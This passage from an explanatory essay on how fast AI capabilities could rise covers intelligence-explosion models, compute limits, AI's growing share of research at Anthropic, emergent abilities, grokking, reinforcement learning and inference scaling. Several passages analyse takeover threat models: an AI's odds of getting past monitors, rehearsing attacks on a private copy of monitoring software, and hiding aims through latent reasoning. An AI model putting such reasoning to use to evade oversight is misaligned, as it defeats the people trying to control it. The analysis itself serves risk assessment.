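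Jones's equation was also built for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It doesn't limit how much work people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, some experiments can't start until others have finished.

### Whether compute would hold the loop back

The calculation of a tenfold pace leaves out the computers that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple formula in which research depends on labour to the power one-third and on compute to the power two-thirds. If labour grows a thousandfold and compute stays the same, research grows only tenfold. With this formula, r falls to a third of its previous value, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and the feedback loop slows down instead of exploding.

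The formula may be wrong in either direction. If clever researchers could make progress with very few experiments, labour would be a good substitute for compute and the limit would be weak, but if every idea needed a large test, extra labour would soon be useless. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compared the use of compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It found that labour could replace compute under its baseline model, but that each was nearly useless without the other under a second model, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

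The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but some inventions are valuable only at scale. The transformer's gains, for example, are fairly small with little training compute and become large as compute increases. More efficient software doesn't automatically solve the problem, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also makes the models that experiments must predict larger by the same factor.

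Even a firm compute limit might allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a standard economic formula in which labour and compute are hard to substitute for one another. Under this formula, unlimited superintelligent researchers with today's compute would improve software about 30 times as fast as now. If half of progress comes from software, that is 15 years of overall progress in one year. The ceiling of 30 assumes that labour and compute are about equally scarce now, and it is higher if companies have had more compute than their researchers could use well.

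A compute limit would also do little to prevent a sudden burst when AI research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run once AI reached expert level. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests, AI systems produced about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

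Suppose research labour rises a thousandfold overnight and compute stays fixed. If the pace of software progress scales with labour to the power one-third, software improves ten times as fast from the first day. Forethought's formula gives almost the same figure if labour and compute have equal weight. Progress then slows because r is below 1. The table compares this scenario with Chan and colleagues' calculation, which has no compute limit but starts from today's pace. The table shows total software progress since full automation, measured in months at today's pace. The compute-limited column uses λ = 1 and r = 1.39 before the adjustment for compute.

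| Time since full automation | No compute limit, starting at today's pace | Compute limit, labour up a thousandfold at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 17 months | 37 months |
| 18 months | 49 months | 43 months |

In the first year, the loop that eventually "fizzles" produces more progress than the one that eventually "explodes". Whether r is above 1 determines the long-run outcome, but how sudden the change seems in the first few months depends more on how abruptly the extra labour is added.

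### How much of the research AI already does

Companies are unlikely to automate all their research at once. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves for use rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as coding and overseeing training, from research.

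A better measure is the share of all research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI is also getting better at choosing what to do. In one of the company's tests, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its model Claude had to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

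The tasks that remain could hold everything else back. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people had to do the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s, the speed is

1 / (1 − s).

With 90% of research automated, it is 10 times as fast as with no automation. At 95% it is 20 times as fast and at 99% it is 100 times, so most of the gain comes near full automation. If the automated share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, as it did on average between March and August, it would reach 91% after 13 months and research would be 11 times as fast as with no automation. One month later, the share would be 96% and research would be 25 times as fast. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce a sudden speedup in research without any new discovery.

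The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate, in which case the share would level off instead of climbing steadily. Two figures from one company aren't enough to tell which will happen. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can lead to an explosion even if some tasks stay difficult, but add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

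AI's share of work may also overstate the labour it saves. In an earlier study, Anthropic surveyed its employees and found that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would have done otherwise, such as building convenient displays of data. Such tasks raise AI's share of the total without replacing work that people used to do.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

A more direct test is whether AI progress has got faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from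 other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present boost at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's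 staff report a boost of about twelvefold, but self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and criticised its use of a staff survey because of the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. The review also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

Other estimates of the labour needed are lower. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that making researchers five times as fast would double overall progress. It also reported that another group's model implied researchers would need to be about eight times as fast to achieve this.

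Part of the acceleration may come from compute instead. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A loop that needs new hardware at every turn could still be fast, but not much faster than companies could obtain the hardware.

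A twofold speed-up is evidence that the loop exists, but not that p is above 1, because a single increase in labour would also make progress faster for a time. To test whether p is above 1, researchers would have to see whether the pace keeps rising when hiring and compute grow at their old rates. Chan and colleagues thought in September that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

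### Whether the models give a jump

With the best available estimates, the models mostly produce a very fast rise in capability that still passes through intermediate levels. Even the optimistic calculation, in which progress is ten times faster, gives people more than a year after full automation, and automation itself is arriving in stages. A company that wanted to pause every few months to test a new system would therefore have intermediate systems to test. Much of the danger would come from competition, which might lead the company not to pause.

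The same equations could still produce a jump in two ways. Automation could be nearly useless until the last difficult tasks are automated, and then provide a workforce of millions within weeks. Or the gain per generation could become so large that each new model skipped the levels people needed to study. Neither requires an asymptote or an r that stays above 1.

Training time affects both. In the compute-limited example, the first three months after automation bring 19 months of software progress. If the company can use those gains only by training a new model from scratch, they all appear at once in one system. If it can keep improving its existing model instead, they are spread over many smaller steps. Forethought adds that more efficient software could shorten training runs. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company that had been training for three months could either train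 an equally good model in about three weeks or train a much better one in three months. Shorter runs would let people test new models more often and make each step smaller.

Each generation is a single step in the equations, which leave out what happens during a training run. Developers can save and test copies of a model as it trains, but these tests would reveal the ability levels between one generation and the next only if the model's abilities appear gradually.

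## Experiments on sudden gains from training

During a training run, developers watch the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as models get bigger and train for longer, and developers can forecast it well. But they can't tell from the loss whether a model has learned to add three-digit numbers or to break into a computer. Some abilities have appeared far more abruptly than the loss fell.

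### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. Accuracy on sums with two- and three-digit numbers stayed near zero in the smaller versions of GPT-3, even as compute increased, then jumped in the version with 13 billion weights. Some training techniques also helped only above a certain model size. Training models to follow written instructions made those with up to 8 billion weights worse at new tasks, but made much larger ones better.

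People failed to predict these thresholds. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its makers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and three times as many weights, later beat chance on the test.

Many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave full marks for the right answer and nothing for a near miss. Suppose that a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability a. If errors are independent, its chance of completing the task is aⁿ. For 50 steps:

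| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

When a task succeeds only if every one of its many steps is correct, a model whose accuracy per step improves steadily from 80% to 90% seems to make no progress, because a test with 100 such tasks would probably record no successes at either level. The last few points of accuracy per step then raise its success rate on whole tasks from near zero to about 60%.

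Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict rule but asked many more questions, the small models were occasionally right, at about the rate the formula predicts. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

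All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes realistic, though. An intruder who gets 49 steps right and sets off an alarm on the fiftieth has failed. On a task like that, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% makes success about eight times as likely, and parts of a takeover attempt could be similar. Modest improvements in self-checking can also have a large effect on long tasks, because an agent that gets 98% of steps right and then corrects half its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right. To see such a change coming, people would have to measure accuracy on each step rather than count only completed tasks.

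Measuring each step of a task doesn't always make the results fully predictable. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a test on which 19 models' scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose steeply. A forecast based on the weaker models correctly predicted the five best models' performance on every intermediate step, but not on the final one. The paper suggests that dividing the task into smaller steps would make the final result predictable too, which is plausible but untested.

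### Jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice exams by the probability a model assigned to the right answer, so that near misses earned partial credit. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then rose.

Some of the remaining suddenness comes from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The groups stayed distinct under a continuous score.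 The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with size.

A company that trains only one model of each size can't see that gradual rise. Suppose the chance of learning some skill is 10% in one generation of models, 30% in the next and 60% in the one after. The company has a 38% chance of finding that the first two models lack the skill and the third has it, which would look like a sudden jump. It couldn't tell that the earlier models could have learned the skill with a different random seed.

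Zhao and colleagues found the same split in real language models with half a billion weights. They scrambled the final layer in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies relearned how to answer a multiple-choice exam and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large relearned it every time. The two groups differed largely in whether they gave answers in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence about how skills appear than about dangerous skills appearing suddenly.

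Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the network for the cause of sudden gains. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of public language models with 154 saved copies from each training run. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. A model's probability of answering correctly stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, and some of the smallest never learned it.

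The jump came when several of the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words affect the next prediction, began to select the right words. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared at once. Testing only that earlier version's answers would have given almost no warning of the jump.

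Looking inside the network can give more notice. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and followed a similar skill, which depends on a simpler component that has to form first. The time this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the skill. It typically gave 975 training steps' notice, about 15% of the run. A forecast based on the loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe's method needs a known precursor, and researchers had already worked out how small models perform this skill. They have no comparable account of how a frontier model would plan a long deception.

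Averages over many tests are much easier to forecast than single skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a forecast of a model's average accuracy on 17 tasks that was right to within one percentage point and used only a twentieth of that model's compute. The paper concludes that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work on BIG-Bench in which the overall score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not.

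Both findings can be true because a skill that suddenly goes from 0% to 100% on one test raises the average of 100 tests by only one point. Smooth averages are therefore good evidence against a training run suddenly making an AI superhuman at nearly everything, but weak evidence against an AI suddenly gaining the one skill it still needs for a takeover.

### Grokking

A network can also change long after it seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network with about 400,000 weights on division in a number system that wraps around at 97, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible problems, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the rest.

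Power and colleagues trained a small neural network on arithmetic problems. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all the training problems right, but it did no better than guessing on problems it had not seen. It had memorised answers without learning a rule. It began to get unseen problems right after about 100,000 steps, and it got almost all of them right after nearly a million. They named this delayed improvement "grokking".

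The change looks more abrupt than it is on the usual graph, because the horizontal axis gives the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps the same width as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. Power and colleagues also chose settings for this run that emphasised the delay. They left out weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small and that more than halved the data needed in another of their experiments. Grokking was clearest when there was barely enough data to learn the rule. Close to that limit, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the wait by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, scores on seen and unseen sums rose more or less together.

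Large language models see most of their training text about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) lists this among the reasons why the original definition of grokking doesn't fit them. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) got around this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* by dividing grammar questions according to whether the key phrase had already appeared in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical rule, models learned to handle familiar phrases well before they could handle new ones. So something like grokking does occur in ordinary training, but it has appeared one grammatical rule at a time, which is much narrower than a late improvement across all abilities.

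The main lesson for safety testing is that a flat score doesn't prove learning has stopped. Someone who tested the division network after 50,000 steps would have seen no progress for tens of thousands of steps, and might reasonably have concluded that it would never learn the rule.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The method behind reasoning models such as o1 rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. In mathematics the computer compares the result with a known answer, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains. A typical training step works like this:

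1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The procedure then tries to maximise

average score − β × distance from the original model,

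where a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its model R1. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. It also began to write much longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own work, although the developers had neither given it examples of this nor directly rewarded it. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) attributes much of the improvement on hard problems to these longer chains. The improvement took thousands of training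 steps, so the developers could have stopped and tested the model along the way.

On harder problems the same method can give a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, because the model learns only from successes and has hardly any at first. Suppose it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and each success raises its chance by the same small percentage. A model with twice the chance then collects successes twice as fast, and each one adds twice as much to its chance. Its chance p therefore grows at a rate proportional to p², which is the growth equation from the models of AI research with an exponent of 2, until p gets close to 100% and has to level off. On the way from 0.1% to 50%, half the training goes into reaching 0.2% and nine-tenths into reaching 1%, so the rise from 1% to 50% takes only the last tenth. A developer who made thousands of attempts at each check would see the chance rising,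 while one who made twenty would usually see no successes until close to the end.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights almost never succeeded at writing small programs for a set of puzzles during a long period of training, and then improved rapidly. The same thing happened with a ball-bouncing simulation, and with a 14-billion-weight model from another family. With continued training, the first model's performance on its puzzles eventually collapsed.

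*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of sudden gains when training problems vary in length. Practice on short problems keeps improving skills that the long ones need, even after the model has mastered the short ones. If the long problems are much harder, this progress earns no reward for a long time, and then the score on them rises quickly. Developers might make such a jump more gradual by adding problems of intermediate difficulty, which would also let them test the model at intermediate levels of ability.

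Researchers disagree about whether the method creates abilities or draws out ones that the model already had. It can't reinforce something that never happens, so the original model must succeed at least occasionally, perhaps after practice on easier problems. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. In that sense, the model already had the ability, and training made it reliable. *RL Grokking Recipe* makes the stronger claim that training can discover new procedures, because its models almost never succeeded at first. However, its puzzles are narrow, and the models may have had a rare ability that training amplified.

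For takeover, reliability may matter more than where an ability came from. A system with a 0.1% chance of getting past its monitors would almost certainly be caught, but with a 90% chance it probably would not be. Testers could make such a jump less surprising by giving the model thousands of attempts before further training and recording its rare successes, since training can build on these.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects gains from this kind of training to remain piecemeal. Companies buy practice tasks from suppliers, and one supplier says an engineer spends about a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that AIs get good at what they practise, and that the records needed to practise most kinds of work don't exist. The internet has plenty of computer code, for example, but no equivalent record of how to close a business deal. If he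 is right, a sudden gain is most likely in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and an AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics without becoming equally good at manipulating people. That would delay a takeover that needed both technical skill and manipulation, but would protect less against one that relied mainly on hacking.

Each further gain also takes more compute. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included a graph on which accuracy in competition mathematics rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute for reinforcement learning was multiplied by the same factor. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, the third gain takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first. A company that has spent little on this stage can multiply its spending several times over in a year or two and improve its models very quickly, but it can't keep doing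 so. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a speed-up on three of four measures of AI progress to reasoning models. This was a large change from one training method, but it came through a series of models rather than in a single leap.

### From small models to frontier training runs

Nearly all experiments on sudden gains use small models, because researchers can train hundreds of them but can't repeat a frontier training run. These experiments can reveal mechanisms, such as how luck, data and task difficulty affect when a jump happens, but they can't show which abilities a model thousands of times larger will acquire.

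Tests on small models can also make a new method look much weaker than it is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of the period's main innovations on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. According to MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, most of the improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with compute.

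Suppose a new method is only as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁹ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run of 10²⁶ operations, it would be 128 times as efficient. A university laboratory might dismiss the method after small runs, and an AI company that went straight to its largest run might get far more than it expected. A company that increased compute tenfold at a time would see the advantage double at each step and could estimate the next one.

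Methods of this kind also matter for whether AI researchers could improve software rapidly with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such methods could support the case for a software explosion or the case against it, depending on the model's other assumptions. One argument against it is that if most past progress depended on growing compute, researchers might make much less progress without that growth.

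### Latent reasoning and learning after deployment

Latent reasoning, which Sable uses in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, could in principle let a model carry more information from one step of thought to the next. A model that reasons in words picks each one from a list of perhaps 100,000, which conveys about 17 bits. A model that instead passes on a vector of 16,384 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for about 262,000 bits, roughly 15,000 times as much. Its thinking would improve by far less than that, because much of the extra room would probably go unused and existing models can already use many of the vectors they computed for earlier words.

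Latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in vectors instead of words, is also harder to train. People have written trillions of words that a model can imitate, but no similar record exists of reasoning in vectors. A model can train on every word of an ordinary document at once because the full text is already available, whereas latent steps must be computed one after another. Researchers at Meta tried latent reasoning in 2024 on a model the size of GPT-2. It did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required a search through many possible paths, and worse on school mathematics. The results on scale-dependent methods suggest that a larger model might benefit much more. Even without a jump in ability, latent reasoning would make a model's hidden aims harder to find.

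Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its release, would limit what safety tests before release can establish. Those tests measure what a model can do at the time, but a model that keeps learning might fail a test in January and learn to pass it by March. Copies could also pool what they learned. If 100,000 copies each spent a day on a different job and combined the results perfectly, they would gain about 270 years of experience in a single day, without a new training run that people might notice. Perfect combination is a generous assumption, since what helps with one job can interfere with another.

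The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI had no robust and efficient way to pick up skills specific to a company or job. Patel's example was a biologist judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify such images would be easy. Patel argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up a special training process for every such task.

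AI researchers in a closed data centre might invent a very good method of continual learning and release a system that masters everything else within days. Reed doubts this because the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one. This objection is weaker against leading AI companies, whose customers in almost every industry supply real problems every day. But if a company has to develop continual learning through its customers, they will use clumsy early versions before good ones, and people will have a chance to see what goes wrong.

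### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts a much larger jump. Byrnes expects that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a different method that works more like the brain. Once that method does anything impressive, Byrnes thinks superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of further research. The method would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years, possibly in a single training run, and AIs wouldn't have to improve themselves for this to happen.

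Byrnes infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists and that nobody has found it yet. The main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has a fairly uniform structure, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. Like Yudkowsky, Byrnes stresses that evolution did not shape the brain for science or technology. Byrnes guesses, from estimates of how much computation brains perform, that one gaming graphics card could train a system using this method to human level. That would take about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly what OpenAI used for the version of GPT-3 that had just learned three-digit addition.

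Byrnes also explains why there would be so little warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself, so it would look unimpressive until it had solved most of the hard problems. After that, more neurons, higher speed and more copies would take it past human level with little extra research. For the rise to be smooth, something would have to hold the method back for years after it becomes impressive, and Byrnes can't think of anything that would.

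A commenter on the post says the earliest working version would probably be inefficient, but a large company could make up for that with compute. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. People could also make an early version useful sooner by combining it with language models or letting it imitate human text. Even a simple idea can take a long time to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of today's language models, yet they took many years of work.

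By a rough calculation, the gap would last about ten years if efficiency improved at the pace estimated for language models. A cluster with 100,000 times the power of one card could run a method that is 100,000 times less efficient, so the method would need about 17 doublings of efficiency to run on one card. Byrnes's later post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates for language models, which put one doubling at between six and eight months. If efficiency doubled every month, the gap would still last nearly a year and a half. Byrnes replies that the steady progress of language models comes from their dependence on data and compute, and that a brain-like method wouldn't share it. The calculation also fails if compute can't make up for the missing idea, because a cluster of any size running the wrong algorithm might achieve nothing. The right algorithm could then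 arrive without weaker versions before it.

The history of Go programs offers evidence of both gradual and sudden progress. Programs took many years to go from beginner level to matching the best humans. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, rose from about 2400 Elo points to 4000 between the fifteenth and fortieth hours of one training run, according to the commenter's reading of a published graph. That took it from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. The average gain was 64 points an hour, so DeepMind could have tested a series of versions, each slightly stronger than the last, but only if it had planned in advance to save and test one every hour. The commenter warns that the rate of improvement within one run can be misleading, since the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer.

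In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander expects a new method to continue the existing trend. He argues that companies have little reason to abandon language models while extra compute still improves them. If extra compute stopped helping, he thinks companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume from where it had stalled, at about the same rate.

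Alexander is mainly answering people who think powerful AI is far off because it needs a new method. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened for T years, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is T/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the next idea of that size has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander also gives a reason to expect a faster rise than last time. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company could give a promising method enormous compute almost immediately.

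Alexander assumes that the leading companies will be the ones to find and develop the new method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that other researchers are already working on alternatives, including systems that learn a model of the physical world and others that rely purely on reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks the most dangerous research happens in small experiments that attract little attention.

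New methods have usually started weak. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network in the late 1950s, and neural networks were still a minor field in 2012. Byrnes concedes that in technologies with large potential profits, breakthroughs rarely come many years after they became possible. He also expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a code editor, but by August 2026 AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. That makes it more likely that AI systems will help find any new method, and that very capable AI will already exist to study it and defend against it. But if the method really needs only one graphics card and a few people, whoever finds it could go from a weak version to a strong one before anyone else knew there was something to test.

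## Experiments on gains from more computing at inference

A company can give a finished model far more computation without retraining it, so safety tests run with little computation may poorly predict what the same model can do with much more.

The extra computation can go toward longer reasoning, many attempts at the same problem, or a team of agents. These agents are copies of a model that use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one.

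### Longer reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it does about a hundred times as much computation as if it had written 100. It can use the extra computation to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Reasoning models learn to do this through rewards for correct answers.

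OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 drew wide attention to gains from more computing at inference. On that year's AIME, a competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. The gap reflects both o1's different training and its longer reasoning. When OpenAI varied only the compute o1 used for each answer, accuracy rose with diminishing returns, as it did with training compute.

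In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran a simple controlled test on s1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on the same competition rose from 15 of 30 problems (50%) to 17 (57%). The gains stopped after about six additions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Developers have since raised this limit by training models to use much longer chains of reasoning, but a fixed model still can't keep improving indefinitely by thinking longer.

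Longer reasoning is also hard to speed up, because each token depends on the ones before it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a "fast mode" that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, and nobody sells a mode that is a thousand times as fast. A company that wants to use a thousand times as many machines at once has to find work they can do in parallel.

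### Many attempts and a way to choose

The easiest way to use more machines is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and choose one answer. When OpenAI took o1's most common answer out of 64 attempts, its AIME score rose from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring model to choose among them, it reached 93%. About a thousand times as much computation cut its error rate from 26% to 7%.

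The gains can be larger on harder problems. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested an open coding model on a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is 63% with 1,000 attempts and over 99.9% with 10,000. A tester who made only 20 attempts would have a 2% chance of seeing a success.

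Assuming that attempts are independent tends to overstate the gains from repeating them. A model could average a 0.1% success rate on a set of problems because it has a 1% chance on a tenth of them and no chance on the rest. A thousand attempts at each problem would then solve nearly all of that tenth, and ten thousand would solve hardly any more. Repeated attempts can make success reliable on problems the model rarely solves, but they can't help where it never finds the idea it needs.

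Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If a model is right 0.1% of the time, 10,000 attempts produce about 10 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 110 answers, about 100 of them wrong. With a million attempts, the list of accepted answers would be longer but still about 91% wrong. For most accepted answers to be right, the checker has to accept wrong answers at a lower rate than the model produces right ones.

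A second checker with the same error rate would cut the wrong answers from about 100 to about one if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, but two copies of the same AI would tend to miss the same errors. Brown and colleagues found a similar limit. Without an automatic check, choosing answers by vote or with a scoring model stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though right answers kept appearing among the attempts.

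Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects practically every invalid proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Software tests are less strict, but they are quick and cheap to run. A business plan, a military strategy or an engineered organism has no such test, and finding out whether it works can take months.

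Repeated attempts also help less when a failure can stop further tries. If a system has a 0.1% chance of getting past its monitors on each try, and each failure has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that stops it, its overall chance of getting through is at most about 1%, however many tries it plans. A system that could practise on a private copy of the monitoring software would avoid this limit. Extra inference therefore adds more danger when a system can rehearse an attack privately than when it can only try the attack against the live monitors.

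### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can divide a problem and build on each other's results. Companies were already using this approach before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists several examples, including a multi-agent group at OpenAI that was involved in the company's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

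Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of AI agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate background information, send messages and summarise work for each other.

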